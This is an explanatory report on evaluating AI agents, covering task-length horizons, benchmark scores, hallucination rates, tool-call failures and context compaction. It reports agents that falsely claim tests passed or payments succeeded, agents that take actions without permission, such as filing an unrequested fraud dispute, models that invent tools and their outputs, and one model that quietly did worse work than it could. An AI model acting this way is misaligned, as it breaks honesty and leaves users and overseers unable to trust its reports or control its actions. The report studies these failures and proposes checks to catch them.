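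METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using. One reason is that METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore better evidence that agents are improving than any single horizon is of an agent's current ability.

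In November METR published a larger evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models had continued to improve on tasks that a program can grade.

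A firm can infer little about other work from a horizon measured on software tasks. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight, partly because the models misread what was on the screen. METR's own tasks also differ from most jobs in having complete instructions and a clear test of success. In follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

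A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so a model may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench show a similar pattern.

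### Technical work at the command line

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks in fields such as software, science, security and operations. Version 3.0 launched with 74 tasks, and the best agents passed about a third of their attempts, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 33.8%. Fable 5 had scored 83.8% on the previous version, 2.1. The developers chose harder tasks for 3.0 because the leading scores on 2.1 had become too close together. A benchmark score therefore estimates how often an agent will succeed at ordinary work only if the tasks resemble that work.

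Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since replaced version 3.0. It drops eight tasks, two of them because every current model solved them every time, and includes repairs to 19 others. It also allows agents eight hours per task, so that time limits rarely cause a failure. The top scores are about twice as high as when version 3.0 came out, but better models and the changes to the test both contributed, and the developers say that agents must rerun the tasks before anyone compares results.

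The current scores are still useful for comparison with ShellBench. In the table, the scores for Kimi, Gemini and GPT-6.2 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. The scores for the two Claude models, which ran in Claude Code, come from Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ShellBench, highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 43.1% |
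| Gemini 4 Carbon | 65.2% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 52.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 64.1% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | 48.9% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of the five on technical work and the lowest on everyday errands. The technical scores span only about five points, and the Claude scores have margins of about three points, so the order there is uncertain. The 23-point spread in the errand scores is much harder to dismiss. Some of the gap may come from the different harnesses and effort settings used in the two tests. But a firm that picked an agent for office errands by its Terminal-Bench score could easily pick one of the weaker ones.

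### Why reviewed coding can go well when unattended errands go badly

Evidence from workplaces looks much more favorable than the benchmarks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

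These results are compatible with a pass rate of about 60%, because they describe the work that remains after people have checked it. Suppose an agent attempts 100 changes and gets 60 right. If automatic tests and reviewers stop 95% of the bad ones, 62 changes go into the program, and two of those (about 3%) are faulty. If the same agent handled payments without any checks, it would get 40 out of 100 wrong.

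Developers can also tell the agent what to fix and let it try again, or discard a poor attempt before it becomes a pull request, which keeps it out of the revert rate. ShellBench's agents get one attempt without help, and the judge grades the result. In the dinner task, a user could have fixed most of the failed notes with one more message asking for the missing file names.

A developer can run a program's tests within minutes, choose which jobs to give the agent, and usually undo a bad change. Many errands have no comparable test. For example, an agent planning a dinner from an outdated email can produce a plausible plan, and the user may not find out that the restaurant is closed until they get there.

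The field results also have weaknesses. Employees ordered to double their output may split their work into smaller pull requests, which raises the count without any more work getting done. Reverts include only the faults that somebody noticed and thought worth undoing. The revert rate can stay flat only while review keeps pace with the larger volume of code.

A firm can give an unattended agent some of the protection that developers have. For invoices, ordinary software could compare each payment with the purchase order and hold back any that don't match. This would catch many duplicate or inflated payments, whatever the agent's success rate. Writing a program to detect a plan that leaves a child waiting at school is much harder.

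## Checking whether an agent's statements are true

People use the word "hallucination" for several faults. An agent that gives the wrong tax rate has made a false claim about the world, and an investigator needs a reliable outside source to check it. An agent that mentions a 2% discount when the invoice offers none has made a claim that its documents don't support, and the investigator has to check it against the invoice. An agent that reports that all tests passed, when it never ran them, has given a false account of its own work, and the investigator has to check that account against the trace. Some people also use the word for calls to tools that don't exist, which the next section covers.

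A statement can pass one of these checks and fail another. In ShellBench's dinner task, a saved web page supported the claim that Marlowe Bistro was open, but the claim was false. Conversely, an agent summarizing a contract might add that the payment date falls on a public holiday, which could be true even though the contract doesn't mention it.

### False claims about the world

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures false claims with a benchmark of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. A grading model marks 24.8 as correct, 25 as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect, and it marks an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. The tested models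 get no documents or tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have abstained. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

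GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 80 correctly, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%, but only 12 of its 92 answers (13%) are false. A second model answers 30 correctly, gets 21 wrong and abstains on 49. Its rate is 21/70, or 30%, but 21 of its 51 answers (41%) are false. A firm that chose the second model for its lower rate would get one whose answers are false about three times as often.

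The same reversal occurs between two of Anthropic's models. The table combines the October results with the current scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Fable 5.2's rate, Opus 5.5's correct answers and both wrong-answer columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model and effort | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
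|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 12 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. When Argon answers, it is the least likely of the four models to be wrong, but it leaves about half of the questions without a full answer. A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, since a model that abstained every time would score 0%.

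Different measures called "hallucination rate" can give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company's announcement first gave the model's rate as 4.2% and later as 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model on an earlier version of its benchmark. To compare such figures, a buyer needs to know which questions each test included and what the number of errors was divided by.

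An agent with web search could look up the heating value of coke, so the benchmark probably overstates how often such an agent would get these facts wrong. The tendency to guess still matters, because an agent that doesn't detect a gap in its knowledge is less likely to search. Jackson and colleagues note that poorly calibrated models may fail to use tools when they need them and may also make unnecessary calls.

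A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Raising the effort setting is therefore an easy fix to try before adding a database or changing the model. But it can also increase hallucinations. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

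### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false claims to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

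This result extends an earlier framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework defines truth only by what the training documents can contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who tune their models for these tests will favor models that guess. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, but it gave a different wrong date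 in each of three attempts.

The paper's remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

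Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 points for 90%.

This is the break-even formula from the invoice example in another form, with V = 1 and L = t/(1 − t). In that example, a wrong payment cost ten times what a correct one earned, so the equivalent penalty is 10 points and the confidence threshold is 91%. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so its penalty is only 1 point. A model tuned to maximize that score would answer whenever it was more than 50% confident, which is far too low a threshold for paying invoices.

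Heavy penalties don't suit every job. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark, it argued that a model should never make up facts, but that in coding it can be useful to try things that might not work. A failed attempt at coding usually does little harm, so L is small and the threshold should be low.

A threshold is also useful only if the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every question. Its confidence is accurate on average, but it would answer every question under a 75% threshold and none under a 90% threshold. Researchers at Princeton University found that recent agents' stated confidence had come closer to their actual success rates, but their ability to tell which tasks they would fail had not improved consistently and had sometimes worsened.

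Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing, but they don't measure how much of the guessing these tests cause. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. Later results show that models can guess less without losing accuracy. In September, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was slightly higher. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse, with a hallucination rate of 59% on the updated benchmark, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI probably changed many things between these models, so the figures can't isolate the effect of scoring. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the penalty for wrong answers.

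Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing.

### Claims that the documents do not support

Much office work depends on what a particular set of documents contains, so an agent's general knowledge is a poor guide to whether it will summarize them faithfully. Artificial Analysis tests this directly with Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of 120 private legal tasks from 24 practice areas. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, and version 1.1 also compares the work with the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

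The extra check is needed because a list of criteria covers only what its writers expected. An agent asked to summarize a contract's parties, price and end date could get all three right but also invent a termination clause. A client who relied on that clause could lose more than one who received no summary.

A firm can do a similar check by splitting an agent's answer into separate claims and looking for the passage that supports each one. For example, an agent might write, "Invoice 4417 is for €1,450, is due on June 30 and offers a 2% discount for early payment." Ordinary software can compare the amount and the date with the invoice. A person or a judging model may have to decide whether the invoice offers the discount, because suppliers phrase such terms in many ways. The check is needed even when the agent names a source, because it can cite a real file that doesn't support the claim.

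An evaluator needs to compare the agent's claim with both the original document and the text that reached the model. If the file reader dropped a page, checking only the original would make the resulting error look like the model's fault, while checking only the model's input would miss the error.

Checking each claim also won't reveal what an agent left out. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one part of Artificial Analysis's coding index because it was more likely to omit key facts. Every sentence of such an answer can be true, so a reviewer needs a list of what the answer should contain.

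### False reports of finished work

Most unattended agents end with a message describing what they did, and a busy user may read nothing else. The message can be wrong even if the agent has every fact it needs about the outside world. To check it, an investigator can look in the trace for the action behind each claim. For a report that all tests passed, the trace might contain any of the following:

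| Evidence in the trace | What it suggests about the report |
|---|---|
| No test command | The agent made up the result |
| A test run with visible failures | The report contradicts what the model received |
| A passing run, followed by more edits | The result is out of date and may no longer hold |
| A failing run whose errors the harness cut off | The model may have described its input correctly, and the harness is the likelier cause |

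The investigator should use the harness's record of commands and results, because the model's later description could repeat an earlier error. Even if the record shows a successful write, that doesn't show that the agent changed the right spreadsheet cell.

Some benchmarks don't grade the agent's closing message. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a ServiceNow benchmark of business workflows that Artificial Analysis also runs, grades the final state of the databases. An agent gets no credit for falsely claiming success, but it also gets none for accurately reporting failure, so a firm can't learn from a low score whether the agent would have warned it.

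To check whether an agent reports its failures truthfully, a firm has to count how many failed attempts the agent reported as successes. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 invoice payments correctly and reports them all as successful, but also reports 15 of its 20 failures as successful. It has misreported 75% of its failures, and 16% of its reports of success (15 of 95) are false. As with AA-Omniscience, the two percentages describe the same behavior with different denominators. The first shows how well the agent alerts users to failures, and the second shows how far they can trust its reports of success.

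False reports can determine whether the agent is worth running. The earlier invoice agent succeeded on 80% of invoices, stopped on 15%, and earned the firm €6 per invoice. With the same success rate, it would lose the firm €14 per invoice if it stopped on only 5% and falsely reported the other 15% as paid correctly.

The harness can catch some of these false reports before they reach the user. When the model returns its final message, the harness can run the tests itself and send any failures back for another attempt. For payments, it can compare the bank's record with the agent's report before telling the user the job is finished. These checks work whether the model made up the result or relied on an old one.

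Even an accurate report may not show how well the agent could have done the work. OpenAI found in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks than it could have, without disclosing it, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the model couldn't do better.

### Tracing a false statement to its cause

Suppose an agent tells a supplier that payment is due in 30 days, but the contract allows only 14. Before blaming the model, an investigator should check whether the 14-day term was in its input. If it was, the model is the most likely cause of the error, although a fact in a very long input can be easy to miss. Kalai and colleagues give a simple example of a model making an error despite having all the information it needed. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. With the same information, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained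 to reason step by step, correctly counted one D.

If the payment term was missing from the input, the investigator should check whether the agent had a tool for looking it up. An agent without permission to open the contract folder could not have found the term, whichever model it used. If the agent had permission but never opened the folder, either an instruction to consult the contract or a different model might fix the problem, which would make this a joint failure.

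The investigator should also check whether the instructions permitted "I don't know". A form that requires a number of days and has no "unknown" option makes the model more likely to guess. The firm can add that option and run the task again. If the agent still makes up a number, the firm could try a model that guesses less often.

AA-Omniscience fixes all three conditions by giving models no documents or search tool and letting them abstain. Its results are therefore good evidence about a model's tendency to guess, but an agent at work may have the contract in its input or have to fill in a form that doesn't allow blanks. When an agent falsely reports that tests passed, the investigator likewise needs to know whether the test results reached the model, whether the agent could run the tests, and whether its instructions let it report that it had not run them.

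## Checking tool calls

Suppose a customer of an online shop has bought headphones (order 5012) and a kettle (order 5021) and asks the shop's agent to refund the kettle. The agent has to recognize that it needs a tool, choose the right one, fill in the arguments, get the call executed, read the result and deal with any error. Failures at different stages leave different evidence in the trace.

| Stage | Typical failure | What the trace contains | Where to look first |
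|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call | The agent says the refund is on its way but never requests it | A closing message with no refund call before it | The model, if the refund tool was in its input |
| Choosing the tool | It issues store credit, or calls a tool that doesn't exist | The wrong tool name, or an "unknown tool" error | The product if the descriptions overlap or are missing, otherwise the model |
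| Filling in the arguments | It refunds order 5012 | A valid call that conflicts with an earlier result | The model, if the right number was in its input |
| Having the call executed | The harness never runs the call, or changes it | A request with no matching result, or one that differs from the command that ran | The harness, and how the model formats its calls |
| Reading the result | It reports a pending refund as paid | A closing message that contradicts the result | The model if the result was complete and clear, otherwise the product |
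| Recovering from an error | It repeats a refund after a timeout, and the customer gets paid twice | Two identical calls, the first without a confirmation | Both, since either the model or the payment service could have prevented the duplicate |

The last column is only a starting point, because it takes a rerun with one part changed to settle the cause.

### Unneeded calls and invented tools

Agents sometimes do more than the customer asked. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, which tests customer-service agents at a fictional bank, reports that many models carried out the expected actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. In the trace, this appears as a call that no request or rule explains. If the agent's instructions already required permission, the model is the first possible cause to check. If they didn't, adding that rule is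 an easy fix to try.

A harder case is a request that none of the available tools can fulfill. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, wrote requests for 296 tools, each answerable only with its own tool, and then withheld that tool. One request asked for the current time in Park Forest Village. The right response was to say that no suitable tool was available, but some models made up a clock function and its output. With no tools available, Qwen3-32B made up tools like this in 5.1% of cases, or 8.8% with its reasoning mode on. With one irrelevant tool available, the rates were 46.6% and 50.7%, which include attempts to use the irrelevant tool.

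Yin and colleagues also trained two copies of a smaller model to use tools, with the same data and rewards, but required only one to write out its reasoning before acting. When no tools were available, the reasoning copy invented them in 90.2% of cases and the other copy in 41.4%, compared with 34.8% before training. The reasoning copy also learned the training task much better, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of more successful training. All the models were small, open ones from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may be quite different for current leading models.

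A harness can reject a call to an unknown tool and return a list of the real ones. It can't reject the call if the model writes both the call and a made-up result into its answer, because no call reaches the harness. The check for false reports in the previous section, which looks for the action behind each claim, would catch this.

Some invented calls come from missing documentation. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) tested agents that typed commands to use simulated email, calendar, chat and document services. Agents that were given no description of the commands guessed at them, causing more than a thousand "unrecognized subcommand" errors. The researchers wrote a short file for each service listing its real commands, which the agent loads when it decides to use that service. An investigator who finds invented commands in a trace should therefore check whether the model's input included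 the real ones before replacing the model.

### Why a valid call can still be wrong

A schema is a formal description of what a call must contain. The schema for the shop's refund tool might require a four-digit order number, a positive amount and a reason from a fixed list. Some model services can enforce a schema as the model writes by ruling out any next token that would break it. This prevents missing fields, misspelled field names and text where a number belongs.

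But a schema doesn't specify which order the customer meant. A refund of €60 for order 5012, with the reason "damaged", satisfies every rule. The order exists and belongs to the same customer, so even an ownership check would let it through. The tool reports success, but the shop has refunded the headphones, which were the wrong order.

Failures of this kind are common. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that in 78% of the failures observed on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the second version of the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. For example, an agent might cancel a non-refundable reservation, and the tool would accept the call because its format was correct. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card.

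Services can also accept calls that should fail. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) sent calls containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research services, and 11 returned a normal-looking answer to at least one. Some ignored a misnamed filter, dropped a filter value that contained a typo, or cut a page of results short. If the shop's order search ignored a misspelled date filter, the agent would receive all the customer's orders and might mistake them for last week's. This would be a joint failure, because the model made the typo and the service could have rejected it.

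The shop can enforce some of its rules in ordinary code, for instance by having the refund tool reject items past their return date. Code can't easily infer which item the customer meant, but the tool could return a preview, such as "€60 for headphones, order 5012", and wait for a second call before paying. The model or the customer could compare the item with the request before that second call.

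### Calls that never run

Some models write tool calls in a form that the harness doesn't recognize. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that DeepSeek-R1 put tool-call syntax into its ordinary message text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial. The harness ran only calls in a separate structured field, so those calls had no effect.

Zhang and colleagues looked for another form of this failure, in which the model plans an action but doesn't take it. They examined Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a set of 100 simulated office tasks that each span several working days. The model attempted every task four times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 400 attempts per harness. A script flagged any reply in which the model's reasoning included an intention to act but the reply contained no tool call or visible text.

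| Harness | Mean score out of 100 | Attempts that ended normally | Attempts with a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.36 | 88.00% | 0% |
| DeepAgents | 58.65 | 53.25% | 0% |
| Codex | 11.96 | 100.00% | 6.75% |
| Pi | 11.93 | 99.25% | 40.50% |

Missing actions appear to explain little of the score gap between harnesses, even though the two harnesses with flagged replies scored much lower than the two without. Within both Codex and Pi, attempts with a flagged reply scored less than 1.3 points below attempts without one. Adding 1.3 points to every affected attempt in Pi would raise its mean by only about half a point, and Pi was 47 points behind DeepAgents. Pi also had six times as many affected attempts as Codex but almost the same score.

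Whatever kept the scores low must therefore have affected the other attempts too. Taking the best of the four attempts at each task raises the mean only to 12.08 in Pi and 12.20 in Codex, and no attempt in either harness fully succeeded. The runs also used few tokens. These results would fit a fault that stops nearly every attempt early, but they don't identify it. One candidate, which the script's strict definition leaves out, is a reply that announces an action in visible text but makes no call. Two other models scored between 53 and 63 in the same two harnesses, so this is a joint failure by the definitions used here, though its mechanism is unknown.

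The flagged replies are still worth repairing. Codex retries malformed calls, and Pi restarts after one kind of error, but neither rule covers a reply with no call. Zhang and colleagues found a later response linked to only one of the flagged replies in Codex and to none in Pi. A harness could treat an empty reply as an error and ask the model to continue.

### Errors with and without a warning

After a call runs, the agent has to judge whether the result is usable. Kraishan tested six models on this, using 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, and introducing a single fault into some runs. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so some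 of the 58.8% were probably false alarms.

Measuring the effect of a fault requires a baseline, because agents vary even when nothing goes wrong. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model left the environment in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout, a renamed argument or a wrong value matched a fault-free run about 60% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. Comparing final states can miss the harm from wrong values, because an agent can leave a database untouched and still give the customer a false balance.

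Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the agents' answers. They ran four models on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault, for 2,100 runs in total. Each task had another route to the right answer.

| Model | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | Correct answer | Failure reported, or no answer |
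|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost equally often, but Haiku gave more than three times as many false answers. For unattended work, the gap in false answers matters more than the five-point gap in correct answers.

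The kind of fault mattered even more than the model. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a false answer. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% did, and most of the other runs reported the failure. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table without an error message. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Agents rarely checked such results. In 91% of runs with partial or garbled data, they repeated the faulty call at most once.

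Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that uses a stronger model to detect problems during the run and mostly ordinary code to check the final answer. The code looks for the answer's main figures in the tool results and recalculates totals. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and false ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Recalculation alone would not have caught the $32,000 error, because that total matches the rows the tool returned. To catch it, the tool would also have to report how many rows the full table contains, which is a product fix.

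A warning in the prompt is simpler, but the evidence on it is mixed. In Kraishan's experiment on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, one line asking the agent to check each result made no difference. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, had more success with a prompt that warned of tool failures. They used 400 tasks with simulated tools, and the table shows the share completed.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Temporary error message | Permanent error message | Temporary wrong value | Permanent wrong value |
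|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with warning | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

The warning restored nearly all of Sonnet's performance after temporary errors, which a retry can fix. It helped with wrong values too, but both models still failed most of those tasks.

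The effect of a warning also depends on what the agent is allowed to do next. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reports that 70.1% of answers were still wrong when the agent was told that a particular result had failed a consistency check. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. The improvement came from abstaining, so the customer avoids a false figure but still doesn't get the right one.

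More reasoning does not reliably help. Kaynar and colleagues found that false answers rose by 8.3 percentage points when agents could not write out their reasoning. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed problems less often than ordinary models from the same families, by 9.3 percentage points, and recovered about equally often. A larger model may not help much either. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested two sizes of one open model on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking tools to agents. Under faults, the larger model kept no larger a share of its normal score than the smaller one, and the surrounding software's error handling seemed to matter more than model size.

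An isolated error in a trace is no reason to reject an agent. On two benchmarks of scientific work, Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every run by agents built on 2025 models included a failed tool call, even when the run succeeded. Runs in which the agent repaired a mistake were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, although part of that advantage may come from stronger models and easier tasks.

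### Scores on tool-use benchmarks

Sierra's banking test is part of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench. An agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's products and procedures while it talks to a simulated customer. A task takes 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33. If the agent omits calls or makes them in the wrong order, the final database is wrong.

When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on the first try and 9.3% on all four tries. GPT-5.5 later passed 37.4% on the first try and 20.6% on all four. Artificial Analysis lists higher scores for newer models, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Leading models usually pass more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, so a high score on those is weak evidence that an agent can handle a large set of company rules.

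Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents at the start, the best score at launch rose to only about 40%. The remaining failures must have come from later stages, such as applying the rules or choosing and ordering calls. More searching does not solve the problem either, since GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, while GPT-5.2 made 19.4.

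Agents do better when the test isolates a single fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong result.

### A small test set

A single benchmark score doesn't show which stage of a call failed, but a team can find out with a few cases built from its own tools. For the online shop, the set might start with these five:

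| Case | Set-up | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | The customer has two orders and asks for a refund on the kettle | It refunds order 5021 once, for the right amount |
| No call needed | The customer asks how long refunds take, and the answer is in the instructions | It answers and changes nothing |
| Ambiguous tools | One tool refunds the card and another issues store credit, and the customer wants "the money back on my card" | It uses the card refund tool |
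| Failing tool | The refund tool times out after the payment has gone through | It checks the order's status before trying again, and the customer gets one refund |
| Misleading result | The order search returns the first page of orders without saying that there are more, and the kettle is on the second | It looks further or says that it can't find the order, and doesn't refund another item |

The grader should check the shop's database and the trace as well as the closing message. In the second case, for example, a grader that read only the closing message would find it polite and accurate and miss the unwanted refund.

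Mazumder and Lia's software shows how to produce the last two cases. It records the tools' real responses during a normal run, then repeats the run with one response changed. Calls that match the recording get the recorded response. Once the agent departs from the original run, its calls go to the live tools, so the shop should use a test account.

Each test case with a faulty tool also needs a version in which the tool works properly. An agent that distrusted every result would pass the case with the misleading result but fail customers whose orders were on the first page. The shop should vary the products, amounts and wording too.

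## Checking what survives in a long context

Context-window overconfidence takes two forms. People may assume that a model can make good use of any text that fits in its advertised window, and a model may answer confidently about material that it lost, used only in part or never received. The two are worse together. For example, a firm might give an agent a 300-page file because it fits in the window, then get a confident answer with no sign that the agent relied on only the first 40 pages.

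### How an agent can lose a clause

Suppose a firm asks an agent to cancel its office-cleaning contract. Clause 14 lets either party terminate with 30 days' notice, except in the first year, when the notice period is 90 days. The contract is seven months old, so the letter should give 90 days. The agent reads the contract, then a long series of invoices and emails, and writes a letter giving 30 days.

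| What may have happened | What the model's input contained when it wrote the letter |
|---|---|
| Truncation: the harness cut off text that didn't fit | Later documents, but not clause 14 |
| Compaction: the harness replaced the earlier text with a summary | "The contract allows cancellation with 30 days' notice" |
| A missed retrieval: the agent searched the contract for "cancel", but the clause uses "terminate" | Other passages from the contract |
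| Text present but not used | The whole clause, including the exception |

An agent can sometimes recover from truncation by fetching the text again, but only if it notices that something is missing. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on long material and kept only the most recent part of oversized inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 called tools more often than the other models, and the researchers attribute this largely to those two models' smaller context windows.

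### What compaction leaves out

No summary is guaranteed to keep everything a later step might need. *KVMem* (2026) argues this from the case where compaction reduces two different histories to the same summary. If a later question depends on a difference between the histories, the model can't answer it from the summary, because it receives the same text in both cases. For example, a cleaning contract with the first-year exception and one without it could both be summarized as "30 days' notice". A longer summary makes this less likely, but it takes up more of the space that compaction frees.

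An exception is also easy to lose because, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression keeps the general pattern and discards exact values, exceptions and edge cases first. A harness can prompt the summarizing model to be more careful. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reproduces instructions that require separate headings for decisions, constraints and exact identifiers, and tell the model to copy items such as file paths and dates word for word. Those instructions would probably preserve the contract's reference number, but a notice period doesn't clearly belong under any of the headings.

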